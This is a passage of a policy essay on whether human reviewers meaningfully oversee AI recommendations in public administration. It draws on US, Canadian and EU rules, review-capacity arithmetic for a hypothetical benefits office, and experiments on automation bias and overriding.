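An agency needs no waiver if its system is not high-impact. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs American border control and immigration enforcement, has classified several tools as not high-impact even though the memorandum presumes that they are. DHS's stated reason, in its public inventory of AI uses, was that it did not fully rely on the tools' outputs when making decisions or taking action, according to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), a personal opinion piece by an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward.

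One of them is a surveillance tower on the border. Its software detects people, vehicles and animals in camera images, estimates whether an object is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. In the inventory entry that Froude quotes, DHS argues that the tower is not high-impact because its software only flags the kinds of objects it was trained to detect. The argument has some merit, since an alert that a person is standing in a field doesn't establish who that person is or whether they may be there. The agents who arrive have to establish both.

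Froude answers that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. Even an encounter with those officers can significantly affect a migrant's rights. Froude also argues more generally that people cannot review an output independently, because they cannot unsee it and whatever they do next is partly based on it. This general argument is too broad, because if any influence were enough, nearly every tool would be high-impact and the word "principal" in the definition would have no effect. The point about the towers is better because it identifies a particular decision, where to send agents, for which the alert may be the main reason.

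DHS's wider reasoning is harder to defend. Under the memorandum, an agency can find a system high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so having a reviewer does not settle the question. The memorandum also refers to "a principal basis", which means a decision can have several. An output can be one of the main reasons for a decision without the agency relying on it fully, so DHS appears to have applied a laxer test than the memorandum's. However, the memorandum lets agencies rebut the presumption, and DHS may have fuller reasons for particular tools than its inventory entries give.

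The same question arises in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. The EU lists recruitment as high-risk, and under the Commission's draft such a tool would stay on the list even if a human made the decision.

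The European approach is better here. If the invented office were a federal agency, it could say that it did not fully rely on its software because 20 officers signed the results. It would then avoid the training and oversight requirements meant to make those signatures meaningful, and would not have to show that the officers' review worked.

### Canada's impact levels

Much of this argument does not arise under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The version the Treasury Board issued in 2019 covered systems that recommend an administrative decision as well as those that make one, so a tool was still covered if an official signed the decision. The directive sorted systems into four levels according to their effect on people's rights, health and economic interests, and how easily that effect could be undone. Decisions at the lower two levels could be made without direct human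 involvement. At the upper two, the process had to include specific points at which a human could intervene, and a human had to make the final decision.

Agencies also had to train staff well enough to review, explain and oversee the system and, at the upper levels, have a backup plan in case it was unavailable. A benefits office needs such a plan to be able to use a stop button. The Treasury Board has amended the directive several times since, and it remains the clearest example of a government saying in advance which decisions need a person. It is less clear about what that person must do, since on a literal reading of the directive, an officer who signs a recommendation without reading it has made the final decision.

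### Conditions the lists leave out

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, takes a practical approach in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and does not interpret any law. The paper defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By that standard, an office with every power in Article 14 could still fail if its officers' reviews left decisions no better than the software's.

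The paper supports most of the law's requirements for overseers. It illustrates the need for authority with the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. To inform overseers, the EDPS recommends that systems show the confidence level of an output and give a clear rationale for it. This is more concrete than the Act's phrase "correctly interpret".

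It also identifies conditions that the rules mostly omit. Officers may have formal authority to override a recommendation but not use it, because they fear the consequences if the recommendation later turns out to be right. An agency that wants overrides has to protect officers who make reasonable ones. The system should also detect cases outside its competence and pass them to a person. The paper's example is a welfare system that finds income records that conflict with the income someone declared. The invented office's software doesn't flag such cases, so officers don't know where to look first.

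The paper also warns that human judgment helps in unforeseen situations only if the operator has enough time to react. Its example is a self-driving car, where the operator has seconds, but a caseworker's problem is similar. Colorado's rules come closest to addressing this problem because they treat the reviewer's time as relevant evidence, but they give no figure. The only numerical staffing requirement in any of these rules is that two people must check a biometric match.

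| Rule | Depart from the output | Competence | Information | Stop the system | Support | Time per case or caseload limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Disregard, override or reverse it | Understand capacities and limitations | Means to interpret the output | Stop button or similar | Not mentioned | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Authority | Competence and training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Necessary support", undefined | None |
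| US memorandum M-25-21 (high-impact AI) | "Intervention", undefined | Periodic training in the particular system | Training covers how to interpret the output | Fail-safe where practicable | Not mentioned | None |
| Canada's directive, 2019 text | Human makes the final decision at the upper two levels | Training to review, explain and oversee | Training covers design and function | Backup plan at the upper two levels | Not mentioned | None |
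| ICO draft guidance (UK) | Authority to alter the decision | Training and qualifications | System's logic and limitations, and the relevant data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| Colorado statute and rules | Authority to override | Training | Output's uses, limits and main factors, and the primary evidence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No figure; "time reasonably necessary" helps rebut the presumption |

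## How much time a real review takes

None of the rules on oversight says how long an officer should spend on a case, so an agency has to work out for itself whether its officers have enough time. A simple measure is review capacity, the number of full checks an office can complete in a day:

review capacity = officers × working minutes per officer ÷ minutes per full check

The invented benefits office has 20 officers who each work 360 minutes a day, or 7,200 minutes in total. A full check takes 20 minutes, so the office can fully check 360 cases a day. It receives 1,000 recommendations a day, or 50 per officer, which leaves 7.2 minutes per recommendation. Fully checking all of them would take 20,000 minutes a day and require 56 officers, almost three times the present staff.

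Even 360 is a high estimate, because officers could reach it only if they did nothing but check files, spent no time signing the other 640, and stayed equally alert all day.

Some offices have plenty of capacity. The triage team at the Disclosure and Barring Service handles three or four cases per person per day. If triage were the team's only work, a six-hour day would allow at least 90 minutes per case, so lack of time would not explain a failure to read the whole file.

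Officers at the benefits office could use their 7,200 minutes to check 360 files fully and sign the rest unread. Because nothing on the screen marks the wrong recommendations, those 360 files would contain, on average, 18 of the day's 50 errors, and the other 32 would go out in signed decisions. Or the officers could spend 7.2 minutes on every file. How many errors they caught would then depend on how early in a check the errors showed. If seven minutes were enough to spot 60% of them, the officers would catch 30. If most errors showed only after an officer had read all the evidence and applied the rules to it, they would catch almost none.

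The second method looks fairer because every claimant gets some attention, but it could do worse under the ICO's draft criteria, which count a decision as human only if the file was properly assessed. The first method produces 360 such decisions. The second, which spreads time evenly, may produce none if 7.2 minutes is too short for a proper assessment.

### What an approval adds

The capacity figures support a more general argument about what an officer's signature is worth:

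1. To tell whether a recommendation is right, an officer has to read the evidence and apply the rules, which takes a minimum amount of time.
2. The caseload allows less than that for most cases.
3. So in most cases the officer approves without having done the things that would reveal an error, and would have approved a wrong recommendation too.
4. An approval is evidence that a recommendation is right only if the officer would have been less likely to approve a wrong one.
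5. Most approvals therefore add little information about whether the recommendation was right.

The fourth premise is the least obvious, but the office's numbers illustrate it. Before review, a recommendation has a 95% chance of being right. That chance is still 95% if an officer signs it unread, but close to 100% if she checks it fully and agrees. A claimant who sees only the signature can't tell which happened. Suppose the officers fully check 360 files at random and override the 18 errors they find. They approve the other 982 recommendations, of which 950 are right. On average, then, a signed recommendation has a 96.7% chance of being right, up from 95% before review.

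The first premise doesn't hold for every error, because some take seconds to spot. If the AI recommends refusing a claim on grounds of age and the claimant's date of birth is on the same screen, an officer does not need 20 minutes to check it. The minimum review time depends on the kind of error, and a quick look can catch obvious ones.

The argument undermines the claim that the officers are a check on the software, but it doesn't show that the office's decisions are bad. If the invented office signed everything unread, it would make 50 mistakes a day. Twenty officers deciding the same claims without software, at 7.2 minutes per claim, might well make more. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites official figures showing that 44% of SNAP denials were incorrect, on a measure that appears to include procedural mistakes.

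The EDPS similarly considers a process to be in effect automated if someone accepts an output mainly because the system produced it. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS thinks the agency should presume that the process is automated and plan its safeguards accordingly. That seems a sensible default for an office whose capacity is 36% of its caseload.

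### Whether easy cases solve the problem

An agency could object to the second premise on the grounds that many cases are easy. This matters only if 20 minutes is the time for a hard file and easy files take much less. If 20 minutes is already the average across easy and hard files, the total is still 20,000 minutes.

Suppose an easy case takes four minutes. The office could check everything if 800 of its 1,000 cases were easy, since 800 × 4 + 200 × 20 = 7,200 minutes. With 600 easy cases, it would need 10,400 minutes and 29 officers. So the objection holds only if an officer can properly settle a large majority of cases in a few minutes each.

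Some programmes may have cases that need little review. Magesh and colleagues note that a claim for unemployment benefit needs little or no investigation if the worker was laid off and the employer doesn't dispute it. But it is hard to know which files are easy before opening them. If the software sorts them, officers depend on it to identify the cases it is unlikely to get wrong, and a claim can look simple because the software missed the document that complicates it.

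A safer method is to sort files by facts that don't depend on the software's judgment, such as whether the claimant and the employer gave the same reason for the job ending. An agency would still need to check occasionally that the files it called easy were in fact easy.

### Whether AI frees time for the hard ones

The other common objection is that AI itself gives officers the missing time to think, by doing the routine reading. Some evidence for this comes from British asylum casework. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of the interview summary tool and of a second tool that finds and summarises policy information about particular countries. Norris (2026), a Home Office minister, reported the main results to Parliament in *Asylum*. Officials with the summaries reviewed interview transcripts 23 minutes faster on average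 than a comparison group, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The policy tool saved 37 minutes a case.

These are large savings, though the measurements were fairly rough. According to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, which reproduces another of the department's answers, participants logged the information for each case themselves, covering 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Technical specialists also reviewed all the pilot summaries for accuracy, and the 23 minutes presumably leaves out their time. In the first months of live use, the ministry's experts checked very few summaries. So an official who wanted the same assurance as in the pilot would have had to compare the summary with the transcript herself, which would have used up much of the saving.

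An official would otherwise have spent the 23 minutes saved reading the applicant's own answers. A tool that searches policy documents can save time without reducing review, because the official reads the same page sooner. But when a summary replaces part of the evidence, some of the time saved may be review that nobody did.

A saving of this size would still leave the hypothetical office without enough time to check all 1,000 cases fully each day. If AI cut the time for a full check by 32% with no loss of quality, each check would take 13.6 minutes. The 20 officers could then complete 529 a day, up from 360, but 471 cases would still not get a full check. Covering every case would require a 64% cut in the time per check.

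Managers also decide how to use the time a tool saves. They could give it to the hard cases or raise the caseload, but a higher caseload would leave each file with no more attention than before. Writing about Nevada's unemployment appeals tool, Shorey reports legal experts' warning that systems bought to speed up determinations can make reviewers feel pressed to decide quickly. An agency that adopts a tool to clear a backlog of 40,000 appeals is unlikely to use all the time it saves to read files more slowly.

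### The Colorado trial

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested the time-saving claim more rigorously. They worked with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department on a tool for unemployment insurance, which pays people who lost a job through no fault of their own. When the reason for leaving is unclear or disputed, an adjudicator sends follow-up questions to the claimant, the employer or both. The tool used one language model to suggest topics based on the claim, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift, and a second to draft questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to.

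Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims from workers who had quit. The researchers assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, and each adjudicator switched conditions from week to week. This produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing whether a person, the software or both had written each one.

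The tool saved an average of 4 seconds per draft, which could easily be chance (p = 0.8; researchers usually want a value below 0.05). Reviewers did not clearly prefer the drafts adjudicators wrote with it (p = 0.37), which were slightly longer, with 4.3 questions on average instead of 3.8. All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, although only half thought it saved them time.

The average covers both quick and complex claims, and the tool seems to have affected them differently. Claims that were already quick, taking perhaps two to five minutes, seem to have become a little quicker, although that result was also statistically weak. On complex claims, the tool produced a draft immediately, but adjudicators spent the time they had gained editing it to fit the case. This bears directly on the objection, because a tool that mainly speeds up easy claims cannot free much time for the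 hard ones when easy claims take so little time already.

The result might be better with a newer model. The researchers used small models, versions of LLaMA-3 8B that they had trained on past cases, because the claims data had to stay on the department's own secure systems. Current models are far more capable, and their drafts would probably need less editing. But an adjudicator would still have to read the claim to know whether the drafted questions are the right ones, and that reading would take just as long. The trial also tested help with drafting questions, so it is only indirect evidence about checking a recommended outcome.

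Its most interesting result is that adjudicators with no AI help wrote noticeably better questions than the department had sent when it first handled the same claims. The reviewers preferred the trial drafts 56% of the time and the historical ones 26% of the time, and rated the rest as equal (105 comparisons, p = 0.001).

Magesh and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why the adjudicators did better, and having more time is only part of one. First, the eight adjudicators were not a random sample and may have been more expert than those who had originally handled the claims. Second, they had no backlog, and the trial's screen put the relevant information in one place. Third, they may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). All three explanations fit the data, and the trial couldn't separate them. A follow-up could do so by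 giving the same adjudicators similar claims on the same screen, with a realistic daily quota in some weeks and none in others.

The adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and their edits improved it, so Magesh and colleagues saw no evidence that they relied on it too much. The absence of a backlog limits this finding too, because adjudicators with 40 more claims waiting could easily stop editing.

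The trial may, however, understate how useful the tool would be in a busy office. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons and the historical questions in 31%, though with only 90 comparisons this result was not statistically firm either. The tool also clearly improved the work of the two adjudicators who said it often helped them find new topics. Magesh and colleagues therefore expect it to help most when caseloads are high and many staff are new. That is plausible, but it is awkward for oversight because staff are also least able to check the tool's output under those conditions.

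### Seven minutes in a Polish job centre

Poland's job centres are the best-documented case of offices under real caseload pressure. From 2014 to 2019, they used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The software calculated the profile with a simple scoring formula, not machine learning, using eight answers from existing records and 16 that a counsellor entered during an interview. About a third of people were given the third profile, which gave them access to hardly any support, and they could not appeal.

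Counsellors could change the profile but rarely did. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports from ministry data published in 2015 that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Another estimate put the figure below 4%. Counsellors evidently knew about the option, since 49.3% of them had used it at least once.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute this reluctance partly to the time and scrutiny involved in changing a profile. Counsellors could accept the calculated profile without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered all changes.

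Counsellors had very little time for explanations. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. One short-staffed office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, almost exactly the time the invented benefits office has for each case. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which allows at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions. Counsellors needed those minutes to collect the answers, and could review the result only in whatever time was left.

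The 0.58% does not show that staff trusted the software. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job centre staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that frontline staff were reluctant to correct the results even though they were critical of the algorithm. Some worked around it instead.

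Counsellors sometimes worked around the questionnaire, for example when someone was homeless, because homelessness was not among its 22 possible obstacles to finding work. Some ticked the nearest answer, such as too much competition for jobs, and one made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Counsellors often made these judgments in seconds, and the record of changed profiles would miss many of them. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), many clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis or adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected.

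Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the legal basis for the profiling was unconstitutional on data protection grounds, and the government withdrew the tool the following year. The Polish evidence doesn't isolate the effect of time, because counsellors faced short interviews, written justifications and ministerial monitoring all at once. Even with half an hour per person, a counsellor might have avoided making a change that the ministry would see.

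Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) builds a general framework from this case in *How Context Matters*. Earlier research had mostly explained weak oversight by the limits of human thinking, which lead people to rely too much on machines. She adds policy, organisational, professional and technological factors in the officer's surroundings. The ministry's monitoring of changes is a policy factor. Organisational factors include caseloads and the open-plan rooms where counsellors often had to ask people about their health and family. Professional factors would include whether counsellors saw the profile as their own decision to make, and technological factors would include a form with no box for homelessness.

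Officers need time to review files properly, but time alone may not be enough. If the invented office hired 36 more officers, every file could have its 20 minutes. The officers would then find the wrong recommendations, but they might let some stand if each override meant extra paperwork and an awkward conversation with a manager. If the office instead removed the paperwork and kept its 20 officers, they would be free to override errors but would have no time to look for them in 640 cases a day.

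## Over-reliance on AI advice and how to recognise it

Officers may accept a recommendation that the case file contradicts, even when they have enough time to read the file. This is automation bias, which strictly means following an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong, or failing to act without one despite available evidence that action is needed.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka divides the mistakes caused by over-reliance into errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, the software recommends refusing a claim because the income is too high, and she signs, although the payslips in the file show that the software counted one month's wages twice. She makes an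 error of omission when she misses a problem because the software did not report it. For example, DWP's scanner might fail to flag a letter whose writer mentions suicide in the second paragraph, and a caseworker might then process it as a change of address.

The definition depends on what counts as "available". If the claimant never sent the payslips, nothing in the file contradicts the software, and an officer who follows it makes a mistake without showing any bias. A contradiction on page 60 is available to an officer with 20 minutes for the file, but hardly to one with seven. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about causes and so lead them to the wrong remedy. For example, an agency might send its officers on a course about trusting computers when they lack time. It is safest to use the term only to describe what officers do, without implying a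 cause.

### When following the software is reasonable

Justified deference means relying on a source because it is usually more accurate than one's own judgement. In the invented benefits office, the software is right in 95% of cases. Suppose an officer spending 7.2 minutes on each file would be right in 85% of cases without it. She would then make fewer mistakes by following every recommendation than by ignoring them all. But she would also approve all of the software's errors, so her deference would be useless as oversight even though it would be a sensible way to decide claims.

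Deferring to the software can be reasonable even when there is a sign that it is wrong. Suppose that a quick look at the file turns up an apparent contradiction in 60% of the wrong recommendations and in 5% of the right ones, because hurried officers misread things. Across the day's 1,000 cases, officers would catch 30 real errors and raise about 47 false alarms. So when an officer thinks she has spotted an error, the software is still right about 61% of the time. If she had to decide on the spot, and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, she should follow the software. She would be at fault if she could have read the rest of the file but followed the software without doing so.

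Anchoring is a different effect, in which a first number or answer pulls a later judgement towards it, even when that first answer has no authority. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people who had watched a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher estimates of the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. An officer who would have rated a family's risk at 10 might see a score of 14 and settle on 12. The score has influenced her even though she has not accepted it and may even record a disagreement. Drafts may have a similar effect. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the text and the writers' own opinions shifted towards what the chatbot suggested.

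Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief. An officer with a general automation bias would let through wrong refusals of all kinds. An officer who adheres selectively might catch the wrong refusal of a retired teacher but miss the same error in a self-employed builder's file, because she already suspects that builders hide income.

### What a test needs

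Agreement with the software does not show whether an officer is careful or careless, because both kinds of officer approve recommendations that are right. A test of automation bias therefore needs wrong recommendations and contrary evidence that participants could find.

Measuring over-reliance also requires a comparison group, since people make mistakes without any software. Some researchers compare people who have an automated aid with people who have none, which shows whether the aid causes errors. Others give everyone the same advice but tell half of them that it came from a human expert, which shows whether people defer to machines in particular. An officer who follows a computer and a senior colleague equally blindly would look biased in the first kind of study but not in the second.

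### The flight simulator

In 1999 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study in which eighty students "flew" a basic simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. According to Skitka's NASA report, which appears to describe the same experiment, the students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever one of 100 events occurred.

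Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The researchers had told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Unlike an officer with a doubtful payslip, these students therefore had no reason to trust the aid when it disagreed with the gauges.

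When the aid gave no alert, students using it missed 41% of the events, while students working without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others. This was because they did so well on the 88 events where the aid worked. Automation bias therefore does not prove that a tool makes decisions worse. In this experiment, it meant that the remaining errors were concentrated where the tool had failed, which is where a human check is supposed to help.

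On average, the students thought the aid failed about three times as often as it did. They had received a warning, believed it and still followed the aid, which suggests that a warning in the manual may not be enough to satisfy the AI Act's clause on automation bias.

Fuller training did somewhat better in a follow-up with 144 students, in which Skitka tested several remedies. Students who had learned about the two types of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with the usual training, but they missed just as many events as the others when the aid was silent. Three other remedies had no clear effect: telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, and having a second crew member share responsibility for monitoring. This shared monitoring was looser than the AI Act's two separate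 checks on a biometric match.

These experiments left open whether students looked at the gauges and dismissed them or never looked. To find out, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. She told them how reliable each source was and varied the figures. The bias disappeared, and students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. A similar scenario about a car also showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that errors of commission came mainly from failing to check other information. If so, the difficulty is getting officers to notice a contradiction, which they may then weigh quite sensibly.

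### Dutch citizens and civil servants

The students were not officials and were not making decisions about a person. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) studied the question in a government setting with three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board that had hired three teachers on trial and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate.

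The researchers arranged the information so that the scores and written evaluations always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, and often had the best. The researchers counted participants who dismissed that teacher as following the score.

| Participants | Followed score labelled algorithmic | Followed score labelled human | Followed score, teacher with Dutch name | Followed score, teacher with Moroccan name |
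|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | All names Dutch | Not tested |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

*The last two columns cover only participants of Dutch descent: 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants.*

The label made no significant difference among citizens, but civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the score when they thought an algorithm had produced it. A large majority in every group overrode the score and dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

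Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no general tendency to defer to algorithms. This is a fair reading of their comparison between algorithmic and human advice, but that comparison cannot show whether a score from either source leads people into errors they would otherwise avoid. The share of participants who followed the score is also uncertain. In the first experiment, 11.2% of those who saw the algorithmic label dismissed the remaining teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Some of the 11.5% whose choice matched the score may also have chosen for other reasons.

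The researchers also did not establish that the score was wrong. It conflicted with a personnel officer's brief written evaluation, but participants had just read that the score was 95% accurate, and someone who believed this could reasonably have followed it. The four-fifths or more who went with the evaluation may have relied on the score too little.

The March 2020 experiment also tested selective adherence. For some of the citizens taking part, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Participants followed the score against this teacher in 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the teacher had a typically Dutch name. The difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (p = 0.042; two-sided, p = 0.083). The evidence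 about algorithms is weaker still. With the human label, the share rose from 6.2% to 12.9%, but with the algorithmic label it rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%. The gap between those increases could be chance, so the experiment does not show that people treat the two sources differently, and it gives little reason to think that an algorithm makes the problem worse.

Among the civil servants the pattern reversed, and the teacher with the Moroccan name fared better. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this mainly to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that included nationality among its criteria to select benefit applicants for staff to check, and had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, a few weeks before the survey. A third of the civil servants named the case when asked for an example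 of a public algorithm. Those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms showed no significant aversion to the algorithmic score.

The explanation is plausible, but some civil servants may have given the answer they thought looked best because the invitation came from a panel linked to the government. The researchers acknowledge this and cannot say how long any effect of the scandal would last.

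A short fictional case also leaves out most of what makes casework difficult. Each participant made a single decision, with all the evidence in one small table and no other files waiting. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves expect that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well. In the invented office, an officer would see about 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one.

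### Advice that confirms a hunch

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, showed 124 Dutch street-level police officers a mock AI system that advised on how to fence off the area around a crime. The system was based on one that the Dutch police were developing. Its advice either matched or contradicted the officers' intuitive professional judgement, and came with or without an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the advice that matched their judgement, and explanations made no difference to their trust.

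Selten and colleagues interpret this behaviour as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports what one already thinks, rather than blind trust in AI. Some of it is reasonable. If an officer and a tool reach the same answer independently, the officer has some reason to be more confident in that answer. But the tool may have learned from past decisions by similar officers, in which case its agreement is much weaker evidence.

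The finding is only partly reassuring for oversight. Officers who resist advice that contradicts their judgement will catch errors that look wrong to them, but they will also reject good advice that should have changed their minds and miss errors they share with the software. Suppose that half of the 50 daily errors in the invented office go against the officers' hunches and half fit them. If officers catch 80% of the first 25 and 20% of the others, they catch 25 errors, or 50%. Claimants whom officers already distrust would get very little protection, which the average would not show.

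### Influence without obedience

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers would stop a discriminatory AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany who worked in human resources or banking. None took part as public officials, but their task resembled casework more closely than the school board's did. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game that tested whether they repaid money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

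Some professionals decided without AI. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow either AI, so the warning did not make them more cautious. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice even when it would help. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

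Nevertheless, the discriminatory AI changed who was chosen. Professionals deciding alone had favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. Even a slight influence can do this if it always favours the same group. Suppose a manager chose between a man and an equally good woman 1,000 times, and an AI that always recommended the man raised his chance from 50% to 55%. The manager would hire about 550 men and 450 women. The manager would also have rejected the AI's advice about 450 times, and could sincerely claim to be independent of it.

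The rate of agreement with AI recommendations, whether high or low, therefore cannot show whether the AI had undue influence. The Joint Research Centre could detect the effect only because it had a group that decided without AI. Most agencies have no such group once they have given everyone the tool.

The experiment also shows why it can be hard to say when deference is justified. The generic AI was more accurate than the fair one on the data used to build them, so a participant who cared only about pay had a reason to follow it. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that oversight under Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. An overseer may therefore have to reject advice even when it is accurate. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer guidance on when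 to override.

The Commission's summary of EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results directly support the first claim. They also support the second in a limited sense, because Italian participants tended to prefer Italian applicants and Germans preferred German ones, and these preferences influenced choices as much with AI as without it.

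### Why the results differ

Students in a simulator followed wrong instructions two-thirds of the time, while Dutch citizens overrode a contradicted score in nearly nine cases out of ten. The most likely reason is that the citizens could not avoid seeing the contradiction, which was in the same table as the score, whereas the students had to look away from a demanding task to find it. The bias also vanished in Skitka's written scenarios, which presented the contradiction in much the same way as the table.

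Some errors in casework are obvious from the officer's screen, and the Dutch results are somewhat reassuring about those. They offer almost no reassurance about an AI summary of an asylum interview, because the officer would have to check the separate transcript to find any contradiction.

Sometimes nothing in any single file contradicts the AI's advice. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose candidates to interview with simulated AI suggestions. Participants' choices mirrored racial bias in the suggestions, but because the qualified candidates had equal credentials, each biased suggestion could look reasonable on its own.

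Effort also affects whether officers correct the errors they find. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. Poland's job centre counsellors likewise had to do extra work to change a profile.

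The evidence that people check more carefully when a mistake could be disastrous is poor. In Skitka's aircraft scenario, students chose the same way whether the nearest airport was close or far. Aviation Today also describes simulated flights in which experienced pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire that they could check. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, then said in a questionnaire that a warning alone would not be enough to justify doing so. No lives were at risk in the simulator, but the gap between what the pilots did and what they said should make an agency wary of asking its officers whether they rely on the software too much.

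None of these experiments varied time pressure, the factor that matters most to an office where each officer gets 50 recommendations a day. The simulator study came closest, since its students had a second task competing for their attention. The Colorado trial of AI-drafted questions used public employees and a language model, but it removed their backlog.

An agency could fill this gap with files on which its software is known to have been wrong. It would give similar files to officers with and without the recommendation, and allow either 20 minutes or seven. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that officers decided 100 such files under each condition and made these numbers of mistakes:

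| | No recommendation | Wrong recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes per file | 0 | 20 |
| 7 minutes per file | 35 | 60 |

With 20 minutes, all 20 mistakes would be due to the recommendation, since officers make none without it. With seven minutes, officers would make 35 mistakes even if they never saw the recommendation, and showing it would add 25, for a total of 60. Training that removed all automation bias would still leave those 35. Giving officers the full 20 minutes would prevent 40 of the 60, even if their attitude to the software stayed the same.

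## Whether officers are right when they override

Most rules on human oversight let officers depart from the software's output. An agency can grant this power by changing a policy, but it has to measure whether officers use it well.

### When overriding reduces errors

Take decisions with two possible outcomes, such as paying or refusing a claim, and assume for now that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Each override of a wrong recommendation removes an error, and each override of a right one adds an error:

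errors left = wrong recommendations − overrides of wrong recommendations + overrides of right recommendations

Overriding therefore reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides hit wrong recommendations.

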